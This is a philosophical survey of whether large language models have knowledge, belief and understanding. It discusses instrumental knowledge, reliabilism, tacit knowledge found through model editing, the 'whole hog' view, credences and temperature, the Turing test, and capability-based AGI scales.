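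The term "instrumental knowledge" helps to some extent here. It lets people agree that a chatbot knows where Koraku-en is without implying that it has any picture of the garden. It also suggests looking for failures in unusual wordings and in problems that require a detailed simulation of what would happen. But "instrumental" is easy to drop, and a reader who hears that a chatbot *knows* something will probably expect what they would expect of a person.

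### Whether this only renames success

If instrumental knowledge is just reliable success, calling it knowledge tells us nothing beyond what the test score already shows. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that evaluators who test a model's output can mistake competence with language for competence at judging what is true.

Yildirim and Paul's definition also requires that the model succeed because it inferred the task and adjusted its internal processing to fit. A giant table listing every possible question with its answer would succeed without doing this, so it would have no instrumental knowledge. But they only suggest that models infer tasks, and their own balancing test records only answers. In practice, anyone who applies the definition without examining a model's internals will be counting successes.

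It's also unclear that reliability makes the *model* the one who knows. *Beyond transparency* (2025) argues that an algorithm's reliability justifies a person in believing its output. A doctor can be justified in trusting a program that reads scans if it is usually right, whether or not the program knows anything. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) asks how to classify the beliefs people get from chatbots. One option, which Iizuka thinks has its own problems, is to treat them like beliefs based on an instrument, such as a thermometer. The chatbot would then be the instrument and the person would be the knower. Paul instead treats the model as the one using an instrument.

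Both pictures are compatible with the same success rate, so we can't use reliability to decide between them. We might be able to use Stalnaker's formula, because it requires the system itself to use the information to guide action. It is fairly plausible that an agent does this when it books a trip to see Koraku-en and buys a train ticket to Okayama. It is less plausible that a bare model does this when it answers one question and stops, unless producing an answer counts as an action.

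Piccinini and Hetherington also treat knowledge as an ability, but they set a higher standard than Paul does. They argue that knowing a fact is a form of know-how, which involves knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact itself and use it to guide action when needed. A model that reliably says "Okayama" might not meet this standard because nothing connects its internal state to the garden in the right way. Paul would presumably agree that something is missing, but she requires that connection only for worldly knowledge. The disagreement about models is therefore partly about how much the word "knowledge" should cover when used without a qualifier.

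### Which successes count

Paul's justification condition also inherits the generality problem, a well-known difficulty for reliabilism. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. The process that produced her belief counts as seeing, as judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window), and each of these types has its own success rate. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists say which type matters, reliabilism doesn't imply anything about whether Smith's belief is justified.

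A language model that answers "Okayama" is likewise answering a question, a question about Japan, and a question about Koraku-en in a particular wording. To use invented figures, it might be right 90% of the time on questions in general, 70% of the time on questions about Japan, and always on the Koraku-en question in that wording. GPT-4's answers about balancing are a real example. It was always right when the wording used the ball and the box, but across both wordings it was right at most 12 times out of 20, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

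Judging reliability by the whole system gives strange results, because a generally accurate model would count as knowing a fact it had guessed, while a generally inaccurate one wouldn't count as knowing a fact it always got right. But the type can also be too narrow. If it covers only this answer on this occasion, its success rate is 0% or 100%, so any correct answer counts as reliable.

Something in between seems best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations closely linked to the one in question, from global reliability, which concerns a method across all or many of its uses. Alvin Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge combined the two. In the garden example, a model would be locally reliable if it still got the location right when the question was reworded or came up during trip planning, and globally reliable if its way of answering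 such questions worked well in general. Because reliability is a tendency, a good test score is only evidence of it.

Conee and Feldman would want a principle behind this choice. They compare talk of "the relevant type" to a theory that winning horses are of "the suitable type", which is empty if we choose the suitable features after seeing which horse won. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to James Beebe and Jack Lyons among others, is to classify a process by the information-processing algorithm it uses. Conee and Feldman doubt that science will always single out one type. But researchers can inspect and alter a language model's workings in far more detail than a person's, so the proposal is easier to try on models.

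### Whether models lack world models

On Paul's account, language models have only instrumental knowledge because they lack world models. In 2023, Yildirim and Paul were more tentative, saying it would take a leap of faith to suppose that language models recover the causal structure of the world, though they thought it possible. A model has too few weights to memorise all its training text, so it has to compress that text, and one efficient way to compress descriptions of the world is to represent what they describe.

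Yildirim and Paul suggested that training gives a model about as much worldly knowledge as its common tasks require, because a detailed simulation of moving objects takes a lot of computation and most tasks don't need one. For example, a rough simulation is enough to predict whether a spilled liquid will flow left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a much more detailed one. On this view, a model would do well on tasks where a rough simulation is enough and worse on tasks that need a finer one.

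This graded view is easier to defend than the claim that language models have no world models at all. Yildirim and Paul themselves cite a small language model, trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, whose internal states tracked the position on the board. By their definition, that is a world model. They were right to warn that the network had more than a million examples from a tiny domain, and that ordinary text doesn't divide the world into squares as a board does. But since one language model has a world model of one domain, the question for other models is how much of the world they model, and which parts.

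If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that human writing can connect a model to things such as uranium, the requirement that the world cause the model's states is also easier to meet than it seems. Instrumental and worldly knowledge would then differ mainly in how well they fit the world, which is a matter of degree. So Paul's distinction may be sound even if her conclusion about current models is wrong.

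### Tacit knowledge inside the model

Paul's standard for instrumental knowledge is mostly about behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes a standard that depends on what happens inside the model. The paper adapts an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990, when neural networks were much simpler.

Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks up a stored statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and uses it to answer. It merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match. For example, a network that sorts pictures of pets correctly may conform to both the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats, and we may not be able to tell from its answers alone which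 feature it uses. With tacit knowledge, nobody has written the rule into the system, but some internal structure causes the system to follow it.

Budding explains the idea with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It correctly completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The network might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might process every sentence about the Eiffel Tower through one shared component, which Davies calls a causal common factor. Both kinds of network could give identical answers, but only the second has tacit knowledge of where the tower is. Researchers can tell them apart by altering the suspected component. In the second kind, this should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower but none about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas changing one link in the first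 kind affects one sentence.

Davies set three conditions:

- The inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences do.
- Inputs with related meanings must be processed by a common factor.
- Those inputs must share some property that sends them to it.

He thought neural networks failed the last condition, because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" doesn't produce quite the same pattern of activity as in "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition to require only that similar inputs have similar representations, as they do in modern language models. This seems fair, since the condition was only meant to ensure common processing, and researchers can test for that directly.

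Budding's main evidence comes from a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in language models, including GPT-J. They first disrupted the model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer about a fact, then restored the activity piece by piece to see what brought the answer back. This pointed to certain components in the middle layers. They then rewrote one of these components so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated answers alone, which is roughly what one would expect from a common factor.

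Budding calls this evidence preliminary, which is about right. Some edits failed to carry over, and others affected facts they shouldn't have. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other places in the model worked about as well, so Meng's method of locating a fact may not find where the model stores it. GPT-J is also an early model. Budding thinks it reasonable to expect tacit knowledge in later ones, but this still needs to be tested. For Koraku-en, researchers would need to find a component they could alter so that the model places the garden in, say, Kyoto in every relevant answer, including answers about which train to take, but still places Okayama Castle in Okayama.

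A model can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. A model that had separately memorised the answer to every likely question about Koraku-en could pass a purely behavioural test without having tacit knowledge of where the garden is. The model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome may have the internal structure that Davies requires, but it fails Paul's truth condition because what it represents is false. Tacit knowledge in this sense can explain wrong answers as well as right ones. Budding acknowledges that some philosophers object to calling it knowledge, partly because knowing the capital of France seems to require a concept of France, but leaves that dispute aside.

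Budding's standard could still help with the generality problem, because a common factor would give researchers a principled way to decide which questions to group together. If altering one component in GPT-4 changed its answers about both the ball and the sphere, researchers would have good reason to judge it on all 20 attempts together. If the two wordings depended on separate components, scoring them separately would make more sense, and GPT-4 would have been reliable on one wording and unreliable on the other.

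## The view that models know and believe in the ordinary sense

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT knows, believes and wants things in the same sense that people do, and that it makes plans and acts on them. They see no need to limit models to a restricted kind of knowledge, as Paul does, or to look inside them for it, as Budding would. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

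### From answering a question to knowing the answer

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models understand our questions and answer them. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it tells them that it is Paris.
2. Mental features come in a network, so one is evidence of others. Whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, and whatever acts has intentions and goals.
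3. So language models have knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

The first premise is supposed to rest on simple observation. To find out whether a woman speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on what a language is. Cappelen and Dever think philosophers of AI usually work in the wrong order, by defining understanding or knowledge and then checking whether models fit the definition. This complaint has some force, since philosophers have failed to agree on a definition of knowledge for more than sixty years.

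Cappelen and Dever also claim that people can tell things with minds from things without them well over 99% of the time. An apparent counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that fooled some users with canned replies. Cappelen and Dever respond that the illusion never lasted long, whereas people have talked to language models at enormous length and still say that the models answer their questions.

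The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from easy cases, such as people and refrigerators. A birdwatcher who never mistakes a robin for an ostrich may still confuse two kinds of warbler. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that we might detect minds only by recognising people and animals, in which case we would be poor judges of anything unfamiliar. They doubt this, since readers readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But language models are especially hard to judge. They were trained on the writing of people who had beliefs, so their output would resemble a believer's whether or not they had beliefs themselves.

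### Whether one mental feature brings the rest

The second premise is a form of holism, the view that mental states come in connected groups. Some philosophers think the connections hold by definition. Functionalists, for example, define belief partly by how it combines with desires to produce action, so nothing could have beliefs without desires. Cappelen and Dever need only the weaker claim that one feature is good evidence of another. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the killer, although he could be innocent. They say that thought experiments like Bender and Koller's octopus show only that evidence of understanding *could* mislead us, which everyone already knew.

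Cappelen and Dever describe an opponent, Adam, who accepts that the chatbot Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They ask how Adam could find out what anybody knows. Teachers set exams because correct answers show what students know. If Adam accepts this inference for students but rejects it for Claude, he needs a reason for treating the two cases differently.

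There is a fairly good reason to doubt that these links extend to language models, which is that links of this kind hold within a population and may fail outside it. Among people, passing a law exam is a decent sign of being able to handle a client's case, because most people who can do one can learn to do the other. Whether the same is true of a language model needs to be checked. Similarly, people who give a correct answer usually have a settled belief behind it, but we would have to measure whether models do. Cappelen and Dever could accept this, since they say that all their links can fail in particular cases. Their argument would then establish a presumption that models know and believe things, and much of the remaining support would have to come from evidence about models.

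The ambiguity of "answer" is another difficulty. If answering means producing the right reply, anyone can see that models do it, but it doesn't follow that they believe anything. If it means deliberately telling somebody something, belief and intention follow, but it is much less obvious that we can see a model doing this. Inferring knowledge from correct answers is fairly safe if "knows" has its lightweight sense, but inferring intentions and goals is riskier.

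### What models supposedly lack

Many sceptics argue that models can't have beliefs or knowledge because they lack something these require. One of Cappelen and Dever's standard replies reverses the argument. Suppose there is strong evidence that Smith shot someone, and a sceptic objects that the killer must have owned a gun and Smith probably didn't. If nobody has checked, it is reasonable to conclude that Smith owned a gun. Similarly, if answering questions requires a concept of truth, then models must have one, since they answer questions. This reasoning is valid, but it will persuade only people who already accept that models answer questions. Cappelen and Dever expect some readers to find it unsatisfying, so they also reply to each objection separately.

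Some critics say that models aim at plausible text instead of truth. Cappelen and Dever compare training to evolution. Hearts have the aim of circulating blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so, and training likewise keeps the network settings that score well. Since most of the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things, they argue, the model aims at truth too. For the reasons Coelho Mollo and Millière give, this argument works better for post-training than for pretraining.

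On grounding, they agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that words can refer to things through a chain of earlier uses. But they no longer think anyone needs a theory of reference to show that ChatGPT can talk about Paris. They treat this as a fact that theories of reference have to explain, and say that billions of real conversations outweigh a few philosophers' reactions to a story about an octopus. The number of conversations doesn't help much, though, if everyone's judgement could be wrong for the same reason.

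The objection about embodiment comes partly from Shanahan, who ties belief to the ability to revise it in light of evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever reply that many dogmatic people revise their beliefs badly but still have beliefs. They also told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had picked a marble at random. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. They argue that being told something is a way of getting evidence about the world. That seems right, although a model without added memory keeps this evidence only in its context window and loses it when the conversation ends.

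### What could justify a model's beliefs

The objection about justification applies most directly to knowledge. If a model has no senses and can't check anything, it seems to have no evidence, so even its true beliefs would not be knowledge.

Sometimes a model can at least state its reasons. When Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it mentioned the band's abrasive sound, the subjects of its lyrics and several later groups it inspired. A person who said this would have justified the claim, though Cappelen and Dever admit that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. In other cases the model's evidence is testimony, as when you tell ChatGPT the colour of your car and later ask what colour it is.

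But suppose you ask a model for the capital of Mongolia, and it says "Ulaanbaatar" without your having told it. Cappelen and Dever think it is too simple to say that the training text told it. During training the model didn't yet understand English, so the text couldn't *tell* it anything. Models also know things that were never in the text and reject some things that were in it.

Cappelen and Dever propose instead that a model believes something because it is disposed to say it, and that this disposition is itself evidence for the model. This sounds backwards, so they compare it to our sense of grammar. An English speaker who reads "Uranium slither quickly and under proper sufficiency or" feels that something is wrong, usually without being able to state the rule. That feeling is good evidence because years of exposure to English shaped the capacity behind it. Exposure to text likewise shaped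 the model's inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" when asked for the capital of Mongolia, so perhaps that inclination is evidence too. They suggest that it may be a kind of perception, by which the model looks to see what the capital is, but add that it might count as evidence only in an extended sense of the word.

The comparison is ingenious, but grammar is an unusually favourable case because what counts as good English depends largely on how English speakers talk. Listening to them therefore gives you direct evidence of the facts you are judging. Most facts don't depend on how people talk. If most writers repeat a mistake about the history of Mongolia, reading them will make the mistake feel right.

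The proposal also seems to justify too much. A model that invents a court case is disposed to say that the case exists, so it would have the same kind of evidence for the case as it has for Ulaanbaatar. A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat, though few people would conclude that it believes this. The natural fix is to count only sincere answers, on topics where the model's inclinations usually lead it to the truth. But then the justification comes from reliability, as it does on Paul's account, and the generality problem returns. Cappelen and Dever show that having no eyes or ears doesn't rule out justification, but not that a model's belief about Ulaanbaatar is justified by anything beyond the reliability of the process that produced it.

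### Libraries that invent names

Lederman and Mahowald reach a similar view more reluctantly. Their paper *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* first defends "bibliotechnism", the idea that models are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written without believing any of it.

Lederman and Mahowald think this idea can account for new sentences, which seem to pose a problem for it. A crude program that swaps one name for another could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it means something because its words and structure come from human text. Language models are much more sophisticated, but their new sentences could get their meaning from human writing in a broadly similar way.

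New *names* are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. In another example, a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until it drew them. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this reliably and left the testing to others.

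A defender of bibliotechnism could try to find a human whose intentions give the name its meaning:

- The people who rated answers in post-training might supply them, but base models without such training can probably invent names too.
- The developers might, much as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But then the same model would produce meaningless names if its developers had built it only to measure the probabilities of sentences.
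- The user might. But a random process could happen to produce the same prompt, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader might, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising answer. But a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has blown into the sand, and those mean nothing.

It is simpler to say that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts what the model will do next, such as saying that Starlight came from Arras. Interpretationists hold that this success is enough for the model to have the intention. Cappelen and Dever instead treat behaviour only as evidence of a mental state, and think it can mislead.

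Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions, though they don't try to prove the theory. That follows, but how much more confident depends on how plausible the theory was to begin with, and Paul rejects its pure form. Millière and Buckner also report a less demanding explanation from the philosopher Jessica Pepp, who suggests that inventing a name may require only a primitive ability to have an object in mind, without full beliefs or intentions.

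Lederman and Mahowald warn that even if models have beliefs and desires, human-level intelligence may not be close. They say that rabbits and spiders also have beliefs and desires, and nobody expects them to become superintelligent. Someone could therefore accept that models believe things without changing their forecast for AGI.

### Representation without settled belief

Other philosophers accept that models represent the world but hesitate to call the representations beliefs. In Millière and Buckner's summary, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find strong evidence that models have internal states that carry information about the world and that the models use to produce their answers. They are less sure that models have beliefs, because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. We normally explain what people do by citing beliefs that persist from one situation to the next.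 If a model gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, no single belief explains both answers.

Cappelen and Dever would point out that people are inconsistent too. They use the example of a hired safecracker who fails to open a safe. If he can open every lock except biometric ones, we should credit him with a narrower skill and plan around it. But if the drill merely slipped, it would be silly to conclude that he can only go through the motions of safecracking. On this approach, we should keep attributing a belief to a model as long as doing so helps us predict its answers. This is sensible, but it means that whether a model has a belief depends on how large and how regular its inconsistencies are.

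Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research programme on propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The programme could go ahead before anyone settles whether models have beliefs. Researchers would need to identify whole propositions, not just active concepts, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. They would also need to know whether the system treats the proposition as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers would like to see a "thought log" that records a system's most important attitudes over time, including both those active at the moment, which a network encodes in its activations, and standing ones, which it encodes in its weights. A person's belief that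 Paris is the capital of France is a standing attitude, because the person holds it even when asleep.

Chalmers expects that we may need to replace the words "belief" and "desire". He suggests looking for "generalised" propositional attitudes, which resemble beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. A model could then have a belief-like state about Ulaanbaatar even if it had no mental life.

His programme continues an older one called radical interpretation. In the 1970s, David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Donald Davidson's version allowed only facts about behaviour. Cappelen and Dever are closer to Davidson in practice, and they doubt that looking inside a model will reveal what it thinks. If a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, they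 say, it wouldn't follow that you were thinking about Argentina. The example is a fair warning against reading too much into a pattern, but it isn't a good reason to ignore what happens inside a model, especially when researchers can alter it, as Meng and colleagues did.

### Phones, thermostats and talk that people mean

The main objection to reading "the model knows" literally is that people talk this way about other machines too. They say a phone is "thinking" when it is slow, or that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold.

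Cappelen and Dever reply that people take such remarks back when challenged. Someone who says that the refrigerator is angry will, if asked whether it really is, explain that the ice machine is broken. But someone who says that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did, and may describe the directions. We can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered a question, which would be odd if "answered" were literal for Simon and loose for ChatGPT. People also don't seem to be pretending. Children playing at knights can decide that a broken stick is still a whole sword, and they eventually stop the game, but users don't choose what ChatGPT has said, and they never seem to stop talking about it this way.

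This deals with the angry refrigerator example, but the satnav example is harder to answer. A driver who says her satnav told her to turn left will probably stand by "told", even if she would take back "knows". If so, people can sincerely say that a machine told them something without accepting that it knows anything, and Cappelen and Dever's second premise needs the step from telling to knowing. They could reply that a satnav is too limited. They reject ELIZA on similar grounds, because it was inflexible and could handle only a narrow range of conversation, whereas language models respond to fine details on almost any subject. That argument is better, but it rests on what models can do rather than on how people talk about them.

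Interpretationists reply differently, that an explanation is justified only if it predicts accurately across many situations, including ones that haven't happened. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is about as simple as an explanation by gravity but predicts less. Lederman and Mahowald cite the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought that attributing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but not very useful, because we already understand how it works. Attributing beliefs is more useful for machines we don't understand, and we largely don't understand how language models work. Chalmers also allows that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, and he can say this without attributing a mind to it.

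People may mean what they say about models literally and still be wrong, as they were when they said that the sun went round the Earth. Keeling and Street (2024) make this point in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* about credences, or degrees of belief. Researchers often attribute these to models, saying, for example, that a model is 95% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean this literally. Many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they worry that a model might only imitate someone whose confidence is well judged. That worry would make little sense if "confidence" were just a name for a useful number.

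Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models have credences. They also doubt that researchers can measure them. One common method is to ask a question 100 times and count how often the model gives each answer. But the count depends on a setting called the temperature, which the user chooses. The network gives each possible next token a score *x*, and the temperature *T* controls how the scores become probabilities:

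*pₖ* = e^(*xₖ*/*T*) / Σ*ᵢ* e^(*xᵢ*/*T*)

Suppose there are only two possible answers, each a single token, and their scores differ by 2. At a temperature of 1, the model will give the favoured answer about 88 times in 100. At 0.5 the figure rises to 98, and at 2 it falls to 73. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't change any credence they store. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual setting in training, but they say there is still no good account of why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief. A researcher's claim that a model is 98% confident may therefore be meaningful but false, even if the model has credences.

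## The view that capability should decide

Suppose a hospital tries out a program that warns doctors when two medicines are dangerous together, and the program is right more often than the hospital's pharmacists. Many people would say that this settles the matter, and that asking whether the program "really knows" about medicines is a waste of time. They could mean either of two things, which people often run together:

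- Capability is knowledge. Giving the right warnings reliably, in the full range of cases, is what knowing about dangerous combinations consists in.
- Only capability matters. The hospital should care whether the warnings are right, and it makes no difference whether the program knows anything.

The claim that capability is knowledge and the claim that only capability matters are open to different objections. If a program could give all the right warnings and still obviously know nothing, the first claim would be false, but a hospital might buy the program anyway. To refute the second claim, a critic would have to find something the hospital ought to care about that no test of the program's abilities would reveal.

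### Turing's oral exam

Both ideas appear in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed a game rather than settle whether machines can think by studying how people use the word "think", which he said would make it a question for an opinion poll. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and we see whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

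Turing defended his game as a way of finding out whether someone understands something, even though he called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which sounds like the claim that only capability matters. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that oral examiners already use a version of the game to find out whether a student understands the material or has learned the answers parrot fashion. He imagined asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, and the machine replying that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like this.

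Turing's imitation game is closer to the claim that capability is knowledge, though he offered it as a criterion for thinking, not a definition. He also allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the game, so failure wouldn't prove much, although success would count in the machine's favour.

The oral exam seems a better test than the game in which a judge guesses who is human, because an examiner who can follow up on a suspicious answer learns far more about what somebody knows. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a 2025 experiment in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. It would be odd to conclude from this that GPT-4.5 understood more than the humans did.

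The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was blunter than Turing. In 1984 he said that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and the difference has no practical importance. The comparison works because everyone agrees about what submarines can do, whether or not they call it swimming. But people who deny that language models know anything often expect them to fail on unfamiliar problems. Dijkstra's remark is fair only if saying that a machine thinks or knows things implies nothing about how it will perform.

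### Who understands water

In *Meaningful*, a 2019 parable on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines two children reading a sentence an AI wrote about boys who splash each other until they are sopping wet. One child is impressed that the AI understands water. The other says it only understands how the word "water" relates to other words, and has no idea what being wet feels like.

Two chemists overhear the children and have the same argument about them. The children can connect the look of water with its feel and taste, but have never heard of hydrogen or oxygen. Two angels then have the same argument about the chemists, who suspect there are levels of reality below chemistry but can't grasp them.

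Alexander explained in a comment that he was arguing against the idea of a privileged level. Language, sense experience and chemistry are each a system of knowledge, and they match one another in various ways. He thought people had weaker grounds for claiming that they understood the real thing and somebody else was only shuffling symbols.

The parable makes it hard to believe in a single threshold of real understanding that people happen to have passed and language models haven't. On this picture, understanding water comes in degrees, and the AI has some of it, but each level brings abilities that the others lack. For example, the child can tell whether there is water in a glass, and the chemist can say what will happen to an iron nail left in the water.

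One of Alexander's readers pressed this point about GPT-2, an early language model. A person can read an explanation of how to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and then do it, but GPT-2 treated an explanation only as more text to imitate, never as instructions *about* anything. This was a good objection because it named something GPT-2 couldn't do. Later models can follow written instructions, so it doesn't apply to them. Someone who thinks capability should decide would likewise ask the second child what the AI can't do with water.

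### Scales that ignore how a system works

Most scales for measuring progress towards AGI are based on this view. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one called "Levels of AGI". Its first principle is to judge capabilities, not processes, so a system can qualify as AGI without being conscious or understanding anything in a human way.

The scale grades performance and generality separately. The performance levels are "emerging" (roughly the level of an unskilled person), "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow, for a system that does one task, or general, for one that does a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can therefore be superhuman and narrow, while ChatGPT in 2023 was general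 but only "emerging".

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, also considers only what a system accomplishes. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, learning and reasoning. The system takes the same tests as a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and its score for each faculty is the percentage of those adults it outperforms. The tests should be "held out", or kept unpublished, so that the answers can't appear in any system's training data.

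Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores for actual models. Their definition of AGI gives ten points to each of ten abilities, and 100 points means AGI:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
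| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The points for general knowledge are split equally between common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A typical question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. GPT-4 already had most of these points, so general knowledge accounts for only one of the 30 points by which GPT-5 beat it. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so its score of 57 doesn't represent the best current systems.

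The scale also treats having facts and not inventing them as separate abilities. Four of the ten points for memory retrieval are for not making things up. One sample question asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, though he never fought one. GPT-5 got nine out of ten for general knowledge and none of these four. A philosopher would probably count both abilities as part of knowledge, since someone who confidently describes Napoleon's victories in South Africa gives us a reason to doubt their other answers about him.

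These scales don't ignore process entirely. Burnell and colleagues want to test a whole system, including its tools, though they admit this is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a workaround that can hide a poor memory. If a chatbot looks up the answer to a history question, it is using an ability under the first approach but covering up a weakness under the second. Testing the whole system makes more sense for predicting what it will do in an office, while testing the parts is more useful for working out why it fails.

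### The claim that general intelligence is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argues that it does. It defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires both breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). The paper gives no exact threshold and relies instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, even though they are good at arithmetic.

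Chen and colleagues' argument is usually read as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept whatever best explains the evidence. We infer that other people understand things from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines. As Johnson describes it, they sort the evidence into three tiers: holding an adequate conversation, performing like an expert (such as by winning olympiad gold medals), and making revolutionary discoveries. They held that models had reached the first two, and that it would be unfair to require the third when so few humans reach it.

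The comment is about intelligence, but several of its answers to objections bear on knowledge:

- Some critics say that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns in their training text and so must fail on new problems. Olympiad problems are new each year, so the gold medals are a good answer. Chen and colleagues also say that all intelligence must extract structure from correlational data. That is too quick, because people also learn by intervening, as Goddu and colleagues' traffic-light example brings out.
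- On the charge that models lack world models, they reply that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. This is a much weaker requirement than Yildirim and Paul's, which concerns the structure of a model's internal states. A long enough list of stored answers would meet it.
- They say that models are making things up less often, and that people have false memories too. This is a reasonable defence of a model's intelligence. It is less help with knowledge, because a person with a false memory of Napoleon doesn't know the thing they misremember.
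- To the objection that models don't set their own goals, they answer that the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone consulted it. The comparison works even better for knowledge than for intelligence. An expert who never volunteers anything knows just as much as a talkative one.

Chen and colleagues think AGI has arrived, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave a leading model 57 out of 100 a few months earlier. Both judge by capability, but capability can't settle the question until people agree which capabilities they mean. Aguilera Briones explains how such a disagreement can arise, using the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult on many individual tasks. That conclusion can follow if AGI is defined as good results on a broad set of tasks. But the standard tests of what a well-educated adult can do cover a full profile of abilities, and a system with no long-term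 memory doesn't have that profile. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the *Nature* comment, similarly describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities and concludes that AI has reached it in one sense but not in another.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without any intelligence. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. The machine could discuss sonnets as well as anyone, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers.

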